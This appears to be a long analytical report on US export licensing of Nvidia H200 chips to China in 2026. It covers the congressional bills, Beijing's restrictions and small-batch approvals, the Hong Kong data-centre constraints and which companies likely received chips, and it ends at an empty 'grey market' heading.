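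### The American dispute over the sales

Supporters and opponents of the sales both say they want the United States to stay ahead in AI, but they disagree about whether selling the H200 helps.

The simplest argument for the sales is that they bring in money for Nvidia, which can spend it on research, and for the US government, which takes 25%. But even in Nvidia's best quarter under the policy, the sales made up only about 2.2% of its data centre revenue, and $600 million is a tiny amount for the US Treasury. The sales could have become much larger if Beijing had let in every chip that Washington licensed. At the level they reached, revenue is a weak reason to accept a serious security risk, if there is one.

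Nvidia and the administration put more weight on keeping Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. Developers write software for its chips using Nvidia's own programming tools, and moving that software to another company's chips takes time and effort. If Chinese companies keep buying from Nvidia, they have less reason to move to Huawei, and Huawei has fewer customers to fund the development of better chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April that "to concede that market" would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

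Critics reply that China will use the American chips to keep up while it builds its own industry. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports, which are meant to reduce dependence on American technology, partly support this view. Washington's sudden halt to H20 sales in 2025 also weakens the argument that sales will keep China dependent. That dependence would last only if both governments allowed the sales for years, and neither has shown much sign of doing so.

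The administration also argued that the H200 would add little to what China could already get. Bloomberg Government, citing one person familiar with the discussions, reported that Trump decided to allow the sales after concluding that Huawei offered AI systems with comparable performance. Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, so the comparison may be fair for a single system, but it does not account for how many such systems Huawei can build. Applications for 3.4 million American chips in about six months suggest that Chinese companies could not get all the computing power they wanted at home, even if some of the applications overlapped.

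### Military use and computing power

Opponents worry most about the Chinese military. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January that the sales were a "wrong path" that would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. The White House's top technology adviser defended the sales in the administration's first public testimony on the policy, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

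The rule forbids military use and military users, but critics say BIS approved companies that the Pentagon considers linked to the Chinese military. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of such companies, although Inquisitr notes that the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after they had received their licences.

Being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself block an export licence, because the list and the export rules use different tests. The list mainly restricts business with the Defense Department. BIS asks whether a buyer is a "military end user" under its own definition, which a listed company may not meet. Tencent has called its inclusion on the list a mistake.

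The published licence records do not show that ByteDance or Tencent planned to use H200s for military work. But a general-purpose model trained for an office assistant could also help a military planner, and BIS has few ways of finding out who eventually uses it. The ban on military use is therefore more likely to stop an army laboratory from openly buying chips than to stop the armed forces from benefiting from civilian models.

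In a related objection about overall computing power, Mast said in January that if Nvidia's chips "were sold freely" to the Chinese Communist Party, it "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race", quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

The administration says the sales are restricted. Under this policy, China can get at most half as many H200s as American customers have, and no Blackwell chips. BIS says the conditions are meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

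The cap probably prevents China from overtaking the United States through H200 purchases alone, particularly since American companies have moved on to faster chips, but it does much less to stop China from narrowing the gap. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers, the cap would still let it sell 500,000 to China. How much those chips would matter depends on how many chips Chinese companies could otherwise get, which is the main factual question behind the dispute.

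Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said in July that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip" in wider negotiations with China. He also criticised the Commerce Department for not adding any Chinese company to an export control list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to China* (2026). The truce with Xi is an obvious possible reason for the gap. If so, approval of a chip sale could depend on trade talks as well as on the chip.

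### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress began trying to limit the policy almost immediately. Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025 to give Congress a say over chip exports. His committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026). That version would also have written important security requirements from the January rule into law, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). BIS could then no longer have removed those requirements without Congress changing the law.

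By July, lawmakers were trying to attach three export control bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a measure attached to it has a much better chance of passing than one that needs its own vote.

The bills gained support in November after reports that Huang had been in a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Lawmakers and campaigners said the news made new limits more likely, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, spoke of a growing consensus.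 On 16 November, BIS also issued a rule on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to add the three bills to the defence package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was necessary, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The bills would work as follows:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.
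- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, to catch smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that Chinese companies need to make advanced chips themselves.

The H200 is below Blackwell's level, so the 18-month ban would not cover it. BIS could still license H200 sales, but Congress would have 30 days to stop each one. Even if Congress rarely did so, this could discourage Chinese buyers, who could not be sure of getting their chips until the 30 days had passed.

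Nvidia helped defeat a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, in 2025. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican senator Jim Banks accused Huang of spending $5 million to lobby against that bill and of now supporting the new one. The Senate plans to question Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department issued the licences, at a hearing about Nvidia on 17 December. A Senate panel has authorised a subpoena in case he does not attend, according to *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026).

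As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final defence package. Both chambers still had to pass it and Trump to sign it, so the January rule remained in force. Nvidia, however, had stopped shipping the chips.

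## How Beijing moved from blocking the H200 to admitting small batches

For most of 2026, the Chinese government did more than the American one to keep H200s out of mainland China. The United States published its licensing rule, but Chinese officials gave companies their instructions in private meetings, so most of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

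### The block in January

Soon after President Trump announced the sales in December 2025, Chinese officials called an emergency meeting with the country's large technology companies. The officials wanted to know how many H200s the companies would buy and how the purchases would affect China's own chip industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing reportedly limiting H200 purchases to those with 'special circumstances'*.

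The companies had ordered more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each, when Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters' sources, cited in The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. Those orders would have been worth about $54 billion, more than the $50 billion that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, thought China's entire AI market could reach in 2026 (Quartz, 2026). Some companies probably ordered more than they needed because they expected rationing. But even half of those orders would have given Nvidia a very large share of the market that Beijing was trying to build for its own chipmakers.

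In early January, Beijing told companies to pause their H200 orders, according to *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026). On 13 January, the day the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its new licensing rule, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. That same week, customs authorities told customs agents that the chips could not enter China. One of The Standard's sources called the instructions "basically a ban for now".

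Officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the ban was temporary. Reuters could not establish whether it covered orders that companies had already placed.

Officials told companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as research with universities. Tom's Hardware reported that the wording was deliberately vague. This let officials decide which companies qualified and loosen the policy without having to withdraw a formal ban. They loosened it about two weeks later.

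### Approval for 400,000 chips and no orders

On 28 January, Reuters reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Beijing had allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total. A fifth person said in the story, which The Standard carried, that the terms were so restrictive that customers were not yet turning their approvals into orders.

Two days later, Reuters reported that China had also conditionally approved purchases by DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose cheap AI models had surprised American companies a year earlier. The industry and commerce ministries had approved all four companies, but the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) was still working out the conditions, according to The Standard's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*.

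The companies therefore had permission to buy chips but had not seen the conditions for using them. An equal share of 400,000 chips would have cost ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent about $3.6 billion each at the reported price. Huang said on 29 January that Nvidia had not heard of any approvals and that he believed China was still finalising the licence.

One condition under discussion would have required companies to buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to their H200s, so that demand for Nvidia's chips also produced sales for Chinese chipmakers. None of the later reports say that Beijing adopted this condition.

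Some of the delay came from Washington. In early February the State Department was pressing for tighter rules and a national security review before any customer got a licence, according to Wang and Delach. Later that month the United States licensed "small amounts" of H200 products for particular Chinese customers. The American limits would also have stopped the three companies from buying all the chips Beijing had approved. At the widely reported limit of 75,000 chips per company, they could have bought 225,000 in total, a little over half the approved number.

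In March, Huang said that both governments had cleared the sales and that Nvidia was restarting production of the H200. According to *China Grants Approval to Purchase Nvidia H200 GPUs*, a source at a Chinese company said Nvidia had told the company it could place orders, but the source did not know whether Beijing had given final approval. Huang may have treated the January approvals as final before the NDRC had finished with them.

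Washington cleared buyers in May, so a lack of American licences could no longer explain why they were not buying. Quartz reported that Chinese companies had backed away after receiving direction from Beijing. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told a Senate hearing in April that the Chinese government was blocking purchases to keep companies' investment "focused on their own domestic industry". Lutnick had an interest in blaming Beijing, but the continued lack of purchases after the American approvals supports his account.

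Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing in May, but the visit produced no immediate breakthrough for the H200. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that month that the company was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country".

### The plan of 8 July

Qianer Liu of The Information reported on 8 July, citing two people with direct knowledge of the matter, that China planned to let some of its biggest AI companies buy a small number of H200s. According to Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, the South China Morning Post then found its own source, who said selected companies, including Alibaba, would be allowed to buy limited numbers. The July plan is therefore somewhat better supported than if other outlets had only repeated the first report, although the two outlets' sources could overlap.

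Officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek about the plan. The published accounts name these companies as examples, so the omission of Tencent does not conflict with the delivery to Tencent in August.

The plan had three main restrictions, as set out in Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026):

- China might import fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, less than half of what the companies had requested early in the year.
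- Companies could use the chips only for training and would have to use Chinese chips for inference.
- The chips could process only public data, and not sensitive data such as information about Chinese customers.

Officials were still deciding how many chips to allow in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). For comparison, a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

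The training restriction protects inference, the part of the market where Chinese chips compete best. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Allow NVIDIA H200 Imports* (2026) noted that officials were steering companies towards Huawei's and other domestic chips for inference. But it is hard to say where training ends, because reinforcement learning relies heavily on inference. A strict rule would force companies to move that inference to Chinese chips, while a loose one would let them do a lot of inference on H200s and call it training.

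The scope of the data restriction is similarly unclear. ByteDance could presumably use H200s to train a model on web pages and books, but not on private conversations with its assistant Doubao. Public Douyin videos are harder to classify because they come from customers. The restriction would also rule out much of the inference that ByteDance and Tencent do, because users put private information in their questions. It would therefore limit how the companies could use the chips even if officials dropped the restriction on training.

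Trivium China said it would not treat the plan as settled until money and chips changed hands. That was sensible, because the much larger approvals in January had led to no deliveries. This time, the first reports of substantial deliveries came about six weeks later.

### What an applicant must justify

A company that wants H200s must tell the authorities how many it needs and why. According to Feng, it must also explain why a Chinese chip would not meet its needs. Officials asked buyers of the weaker H20 much the same question in 2025.

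Companies can justify buying H200s more easily for training than for inference. The H200 is far more efficient for large-scale training than Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, and most Chinese developers still train on Nvidia chips. A developer could argue that switching would delay its next model by months while engineers rewrote and tested its training software. A company that wanted H200s to answer chatbot queries would have a weaker case, because Chinese chips already do that work. Having to justify each purchase could therefore push companies towards using H200s for training, even without an explicit rule.

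When Lenovo and other Nvidia partners reopened orders in August, each purchase still needed separate approval from the NDRC, according to Goel.

The sequence was therefore roughly as follows:

1. The company works out how many H200s it needs and prepares its justification.
2. It orders the chips from Nvidia or an approved distributor, which must have an American licence covering the sale.
3. The NDRC decides whether to approve that particular purchase.
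4. The supplier ships the chips, and Chinese customs lets them into the mainland.

The second and third steps may happen in either order. Lenovo's notice suggests that a customer could place an order first, but a cautious company might want the NDRC's approval before committing money. It is also unclear how the NDRC informs customs, or whether the industry and commerce ministries still have to approve each buyer as they did in January.

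Approving each purchase separately gives the NDRC much more control than the January approvals did. In January, Beijing approved more than 400,000 chips at once, and the three companies could in principle have ordered them all. With separate approvals, the NDRC can let in 10,000 chips, see how companies use them and how quickly Chinese production grows, and then refuse the next request without announcing a change in policy.

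This makes it harder for companies to plan. A developer that gets 10,000 H200s cannot count on another 10,000 to expand the same cluster, so it has to design its next training run around the chips it already has. Asia Business Daily quotes a source who hoped Beijing would relax the controls gradually, but the procedure does not require it to.

### Which conditions applied in August

The evidence does not show that all of the July plan's conditions applied to the chips that ByteDance and Tencent received in August, even though the deliveries came only weeks after the plan. The table separates the conditions reported for the August imports from those reported only earlier.

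| Condition | When reported | Did it apply to the August deliveries? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate NDRC approval for each purchase | August | Yes |
| Most of each company's H200s stay outside the mainland | August | Yes, to the company's total |
| The buyer explains why it needs a Nvidia chip | July | Probably |
| Training only | July | Unconfirmed |
| Public data only | July | Unconfirmed |
| Fewer than 200,000 chips for all buyers | July | Unconfirmed, but the deliveries were far below it |
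| A set ratio of Chinese chips with each purchase | January | No evidence that it did |

The "yes" entries still depend on the Financial Times' anonymous sources. They are more reliable than the other entries only because those sources described the rules in force when the chips arrived.

The July conditions probably carried over in some form. ByteDance was among the companies that officials had told about the plan, the batches were small, as the plan suggested they would be, and the reported purpose, training, was the same. But Goel and other accounts of the August story describe training as Beijing's aim, not as a condition.

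If the rule did apply, the NDRC would need a way to check compliance. A data centre can switch a server from training to inference in minutes, and a company might want to use its H200s for inference between training runs. Inspectors could ask for records of the jobs each server ran, and the Chinese authorities can demand access to a data centre on the mainland, which American officials cannot. But none of the reports describe such inspections.

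### The case for buying

Chinese companies wanted the H200 mainly because they did not have enough computing power. Wang and Delach, who reviewed Chinese state media and commentary close to policymakers, found that supporters of buying the chip thought China already had the engineers and products to use AI widely but did not have enough fast chips. A developer with too few fast chips takes longer to train each model and can try fewer ideas before a competitor releases something better.

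Some of the commentary was open about this weakness. Securities Times, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported that training-heavy work still favoured chips like the H100 and H200. Wang and Delach also cite an interview in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, about a chip that could not meet the needs of trillion-parameter models. They identify the chip as the H200, but it was almost certainly the H20, because the interview dates from July 2025, when the United States still barred the H200 from China.

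Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, also supported imports. *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, a commentary from the German research institute MERICS, reports him saying that importing advanced chips could relieve pressure on AI research and other fields. His association represents the companies that would lose sales to Nvidia, so his view carries more weight than the same remark from a manager at Alibaba.

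Wendy Chang, an analyst at MERICS, called the purchases "a reality check" for China's "AI chip ambitions". She argued that the top Chinese developers still needed Nvidia's chips to keep pace, despite China's claims of progress in making its own. Smaller companies, which need less computing power, could more easily switch to domestic chips. This helps explain why Beijing offered the H200 only to selected companies.

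### The case against buying

Many Chinese commentators worried about depending on a supply that Washington could cut off, as it had with the H20 in 2025. Chips already delivered would keep working, but a company that had planned its business around further deliveries would be unable to expand its cluster and might struggle to replace chips that broke.

Nvidia's halt in November partly confirmed this. But the NDRC could also refuse a company waiting for a second batch, so both Nvidia and the NDRC made the supply unreliable.

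Commentators also argued that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers, which need large customers for feedback as well as revenue. When ByteDance runs a model on thousands of Huawei chips, its engineers report the faults they find, and Huawei can fix them in the next version. Economic Daily, a state-run newspaper, said that domestic AI chips were already on official procurement lists and no longer just an emergency substitute. Wang and Delach write that Beijing was subsidising the chip industry by as much as $70 billion. In June it had also drafted a $295 billion plan for domestic AI data centres, according to The Next Web. Letting Nvidia take Chinese chipmakers' best customers would work against that spending.

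H200 imports would hurt Chinese chipmakers more if they had unsold chips or idle factories, because each H200 could then replace a Chinese chip. If they could already sell every chip they made, the imports would add to China's computing power without taking sales from them. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export control lawyer quoted by Feng, thought domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap in computing power soon, which suggests that modest imports would have done little immediate damage. The risk would grow as Chinese chipmakers expanded production, because their best potential customers would already have invested in Nvidia chips.

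Security was another objection. After the dispute over alleged backdoors in the H20, the People's Daily asked how China could trust Nvidia without convincing proof of security. Wang and Delach found that these suspicions carried over to the H200.

The reported restriction to public data could reduce the damage from a hidden function that sent data abroad, because the chips would never handle private information. Such a function might still expose the parameters of a valuable model, and the restriction would not protect against a remote shutdown during a training run. Small batches limit that last risk better, because a company would lose only part of its computing power.

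### Nvidia's software

The main reason customers stay with Nvidia may be CUDA, the software that lets programmers use its chips. Developers rely on ready-made programs for common calculations, and Nvidia has spent years making its versions fast and reliable. Huawei has a rival system called CANN, but a company that moves a model to Huawei's chips may have to replace parts of its code, track down differences in the results and make the new version run fast enough.

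Each new project built on CUDA adds to the code that a company would later have to convert. Engineers also learn Nvidia's tools, and new employees arrive already knowing them. The People's Daily warned in July 2025 that Nvidia used CUDA to lock in its customers, and urged China to build its own developer tools.

The July plan deals with this objection less well than with the others. Developers experiment most with new code during training, so reserving H200s for training would keep Nvidia's tools central to their research. A model trained on Nvidia chips can still run on Chinese ones, and a rule pushing inference onto domestic chips would force companies to do at least that part of the conversion. Chinese chipmakers would get experience with finished models but learn much less about training new ones.

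The small number of chips also gives companies good reason to keep working on software for Chinese chips. A company with only 10,000 H200s and no guarantee of more can less easily put that work off than one expecting 100,000.

### How well the reported motive fits

The Information's sources said in July that soaring demand for AI chips had led officials to allow some purchases. The Financial Times' sources said in August that Beijing wanted leading developers to keep training advanced models. These accounts are similar, but some of the same people may have spoken to both outlets, and anyone who worked for a buyer would have had reason to present the chips as essential to China's progress. Still, the explanation fits the choice of companies and the reported preference for training.

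It also fits the timing. On 31 May, BIS clarified that Chinese companies needed licences for advanced chips even for use outside China, which made it harder to train models on newer chips abroad. Trivium China also mentioned a squeezed black market. As other sources of computing power became less reliable, developers had a stronger case for importing H200s in July than in January.

Competition with American companies gave Beijing another reason to admit the chips, although Chinese developers were not in an obvious crisis. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released its K3 model, which almost matched the best American models, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai released models of similar ability, according to Goel. Because these companies had reached that level before the August deliveries, Beijing was more likely trying to keep its developers close to their American rivals than to rescue them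 from failure.

Analysts cited by Feng described the July plan as a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the shortage temporarily while domestic chipmakers improved their products. On this view, Beijing still had the same long-term goal and was using Nvidia's chips until Chinese ones were good enough and plentiful enough for the most demanding training.

### A concession to Trump

Beijing may also have let in some chips to please President Trump, who had personally approved the sales. Trivium China argued that limited imports would let him claim a win while Beijing gave up very little.

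Beijing would not need to announce such a concession. American officials would notice if sales picked up, because they collect the 25% tariff. Beijing could please Trump without telling its own chipmakers that it had opened the market to Nvidia.

However, the most obvious moment for a concession was Trump's visit in May, when Huang was part of the delegation, and no significant deliveries followed for at least two months. The conditions in the July plan also didn't benefit Trump, who would have gained more from large sales with few restrictions. They make much more sense as a way to help Chinese developers while protecting Chinese chipmakers. Better relations with Washington may have been a welcome side effect, but there is little evidence that they were the main reason.

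### Pressure for better chips

In January, Reuters listed a bargaining tactic among the possible motives for Beijing's customs block on the H200, and Tom's Hardware suggested that the vague instructions might be an attempt to win more concessions. While China refused to buy, Nvidia earned nothing from its licences and had a reason to lobby Washington for permission to sell a chip that China would accept, possibly a version of Blackwell.

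If Beijing had been blocking the H200 to get access to Blackwell, it would probably have held out until Washington improved its offer. Instead, it let in H200s in August while Blackwell was still banned. The August deliveries do not rule out bargaining, because Beijing may have decided that 20,000 chips were too few to weaken its position. But Blackwell would have threatened Chinese chipmakers even more than the H200 did, so a government that wanted to protect them had little reason to make Blackwell its main goal. Beijing could also have been bargaining over something else, such as tariffs or chipmaking machines, but none of the reports on the August deliveries connect them to such a deal.

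### What the small batches suggest

The number of chips Beijing admitted is better evidence of its priorities than anything its officials or the companies' sources said, and it suggests that Beijing was balancing help for frontier training against protection for domestic chipmakers. Beijing could have let in far more H200s to help training, because Nvidia had hundreds of thousands in stock and Chinese companies had American licences to buy them. It could also have kept the January block in place to protect domestic chipmakers. The 20,000 chips delivered in August were at most 5% of what Beijing had conditionally approved in January and about a tenth of the ceiling in the July plan.

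AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, awaiting shipment to the mainland, while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Beijing was willing to let its leading developers have a limited number of American chips, but it accepted a shortage of computing power rather than give Nvidia the rest of the market.

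## Hong Kong's role and whether other Chinese companies received chips

Beijing's limits on H200 imports applied only to the mainland. Regulators let companies ship H200s to Hong Kong and use them there, and wanted most of each company's licensed chips to stay outside the mainland. The purpose was to support Chinese chipmakers, according to Asia Business Daily.

The instruction helps Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei mainly by making the H200 harder to use. An H200 in Hong Kong can train the same model as one in Shenzhen, but Hong Kong has limited room for the chips, and Chinese data law makes it awkward to serve mainland users from there. A company that follows the instruction therefore still needs Chinese chips for much of its work.

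### Why Hong Kong suits both governments

Hong Kong has belonged to China since 1997 but is a separate customs territory. Chips that land at its airport enter the mainland only when they cross into a city such as Shenzhen, where Chinese customs treats them as imports.

Hong Kong handled more than half of China's chip imports between January and May 2026, worth about $124 billion, according to The Next Web.

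American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 for a ByteDance site in Hong Kong therefore needs the same licence, and gets the same case-by-case review, as one for a site in Beijing.

Beijing wants most of the chips kept off the mainland, but Washington's more lenient policy covers only China and Macau. Only Hong Kong and Macau meet both requirements, and Macau is much smaller.

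On 31 May, BIS clarified that licence requirements also applied to Chinese companies abroad. Exports to Hong Kong already needed a licence, so the clarification mattered for sites in other countries, although The Next Web suggests that it closed a loophole for Hong Kong data centres.

Because American law treats Hong Kong and the mainland as one country, Tencent could probably move its own licensed chips from Hong Kong to Shenzhen without a new American licence, unless the original licence tied them to a particular address. Tencent would still need Beijing's permission to import them.

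### Using the chips from the mainland

Engineers on the mainland can use chips in Hong Kong over a network. Their company first copies its training data to storage next to the chips. An engineer in Beijing then logs in, starts the training program and monitors its progress. When the run ends, the company can copy the model's parameters back to the mainland.

The distance causes little delay. If each token takes four bytes, 20 trillion tokens of training data come to 80 terabytes. A dedicated 10-gigabit-per-second line would transfer them in about 18 hours, whereas a large training run lasts weeks or months.

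The same line would be far too slow to join a Hong Kong cluster to one on the mainland. Inside a cluster, the network card for a single H200 can carry 400 gigabits per second, 40 times as much as that line, and a 10,000-chip cluster has thousands of these cards. A company with 10,000 H200s near Beijing and another 10,000 in Hong Kong would therefore have two separate clusters and could not easily train one model on all 20,000 chips.

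Running inference in Hong Kong raises a legal problem because users' questions to a chatbot often contain personal information. Chinese data law treats Hong Kong as outside the mainland, so a company that sends this information there must follow the rules on cross-border transfers. Training data such as web pages and books is easier to move, which makes Hong Kong better suited to training.

Hong Kong data centres that rent out chips may also face a new American restriction. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies "significant" computing power. The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies getting around existing restrictions through data centres "in third countries", but Morrison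 Foerster says it applies worldwide and covers later changes in how a data centre uses its chips. A Hong Kong operator that obtained H200s for one purpose and then rented a thousand of them to ByteDance could therefore be covered.

### How many chips Hong Kong can power

Under the higher reported American limit of 100,000 chips per company, ByteDance and Tencent could have bought another 90,000 each after the August deliveries. Those 180,000 chips would fill 22,500 eight-chip servers. Nvidia's H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers would need up to about 230 megawatts before cooling.

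Hong Kong has about 581 megawatts of installed data-centre capacity, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). The table compares that capacity with the power required for different numbers of chips.

| H200s in Hong Kong | Maximum power before cooling | Share of 581 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (one batch) | 13 megawatts | 2% |
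| 130,000 (ByteDance's and Tencent's remaining chips, at 75,000 each) | 166 megawatts | 29% |
| 180,000 (the same, at 100,000 each) | 230 megawatts | 40% |
| 600,000 (reported in Hong Kong in November) | 765 megawatts | 132% |

A server often draws less than its maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, but a data centre has to be able to supply close to the full amount. Some accounts use the H200's own limit of 700 watts, which gives only 126 megawatts for 180,000 chips because it leaves out the ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards in each server.

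The 581-megawatt figure is less certain. TechRepublic took it from data cited by Tom's Hardware and does not explain what it includes. Such figures usually count only the power available to computing equipment. If this one does the same, cooling does not affect the comparison. If it also includes power for cooling, and cooling adds 30% to 50% to the chips' power needs, the 180,000 chips would use between 51% and 59% of the capacity instead of 40%.

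The conclusion would hold even if Hong Kong had 50% more capacity than reported. The 180,000 chips would still need over a quarter of it, and banks, telecoms companies and other customers already use much of the space. Many older data centres also supply each rack (the cabinet that holds the servers) with only a few kilowatts, which is too little for even one H200 server.

Hong Kong currently lacks enough buildings with the power and cooling that AI servers need. Developers can add more, but that usually takes years. TechRepublic describes the city's electricity grid as "power-starved", but the 581 megawatts refers only to data centres, and the city's total electricity supply is many times larger.

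A company could probably find 13 megawatts in Hong Kong to run a single batch of 10,000 chips. Finding enough for 90,000 would be much harder, particularly for ByteDance and Tencent, which reportedly had no data centres of their own there in August. One of the Financial Times' sources, quoted by TechRepublic, said everyone needed the chips but "struggles to find a way to use them in Hong Kong".

Permission to use the chips in Hong Kong was therefore much less useful to the companies than permission to import them. Beijing could let companies buy many H200s while expecting most of them to stay switched off.

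### The stock of 600,000 chips

On 5 November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. The story, which AsiaOne carried, attributed the figure to two people familiar with the matter. Nvidia, the Chinese ministries and the Hong Kong government did not respond to Reuters' questions.

Earlier reports put Nvidia's stock at 700,000 H200s in January and about 500,000 in August. Nvidia said in March that it was restarting production, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could include newer chips as well as most of the August stock.

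Chinese companies cannot have bought most of the 600,000 chips. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, the chips would have cost $18 billion to $24 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October and less than $890 million in the previous quarter. At those prices, Nvidia sold at most about 110,000 chips over the two quarters, and some of these had already gone to the mainland. If the count of 600,000 is right, Nvidia probably still owned around 500,000 of the chips in Hong Kong.

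That would be surprising, because the 25% American tariff on 600,000 chips could have cost $4.5 billion to $6 billion, or less if Nvidia declared a lower value for unsold stock. Nvidia had little reason to pay that much before Beijing agreed to let the chips in.

The timing is also tight, because very few H200s had reached the mainland or Hong Kong when Kessler, the head of BIS, testified in mid-July. Nearly all of the 600,000 must therefore have arrived in under four months, at an average of more than 35,000 a week. Nvidia could manage that pace, but it would be remarkable for chips with no clear route to a buyer.

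Reuters' sources may have included chips that Nvidia had set aside for Hong Kong but not yet sent, or they may have overestimated the total. The report is good evidence that many more H200s were waiting than Beijing had let in, but the exact number is doubtful.

Who owns the chips has mattered more since Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Chips that already belong to a Chinese company or a distributor could still enter the mainland if Beijing approved them. Any that Nvidia still owns will probably stay where they are until Nvidia resumes sales, even if Beijing changes its policy.

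### Which other companies received chips

In August, the Financial Times' sources expected a few other Chinese technology companies to get batches of about the same size. The Reuters story of 5 November is the best evidence that they did. Three people told Reuters that China had let in some H200s in recent months, and one of them said several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

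"Several" normally means at least three, so at least one company besides ByteDance and Tencent had probably received a batch. But the claim comes from one unnamed person, who may have used the word loosely. Reuters repeated it on 18 November without naming the companies or adding new evidence.

Four or five batches of 10,000 chips would have cost between $1.2 billion and $2 billion, so Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter could have included that many. The sales figure does not show who the buyers were.

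The table shows the evidence for the most likely recipients. ByteDance and Tencent are included for comparison.

| Company | American approval | Chinese approval | H200s received |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Yes | Reported in January; told of the July plan | About 10,000, reported in August |
| Tencent | Yes | Reported in January | About 10,000, reported in August |
| Alibaba | Yes | Reported in January; told of the July plan | Unknown |
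| DeepSeek | Not reported | Reported in January; told of the July plan | Unknown |
| JD.com | Yes | Not reported | Unknown |
| Baidu | Yes | Not reported | Unknown |

None of these companies has official confirmation of a delivery.

Alibaba is the most likely third recipient. BIS had approved 75,000 chips for it by May, and Chinese officials had included it in both the January approvals and the July plan. It trains leading models, which fits Beijing's reported reason for allowing the chips in. But it designs its own AI chips, so officials might have questioned its need for Nvidia's more closely.

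DeepSeek has an equally good claim to Beijing's support, but press accounts of the American approvals do not name it as a buyer. Without an American licence, it could not lawfully buy H200s even if Beijing wanted it to have them. It might rent them from a licensed company, but the exporter would have to tell BIS about any such customer. "Major Chinese internet companies" would also be an odd description of DeepSeek, which is a start-up that develops AI models.

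Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* lists the online retailer JD.com among the roughly ten companies that Washington had licensed by May. The search company Baidu had American approval for 43,000 chips, but neither company is reported to have Beijing's approval. JD.com would also find it harder to argue that it needed H200s to train a frontier model, since it is better known for shopping than for AI.

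Tencent reportedly received its batch even though press accounts of the July plan did not name it, so a company's absence from those accounts is weak evidence about whether it will receive chips.

The licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November do not settle the question either. The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and they end in May, too early to show who received chips in the summer or autumn.

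### The grey market

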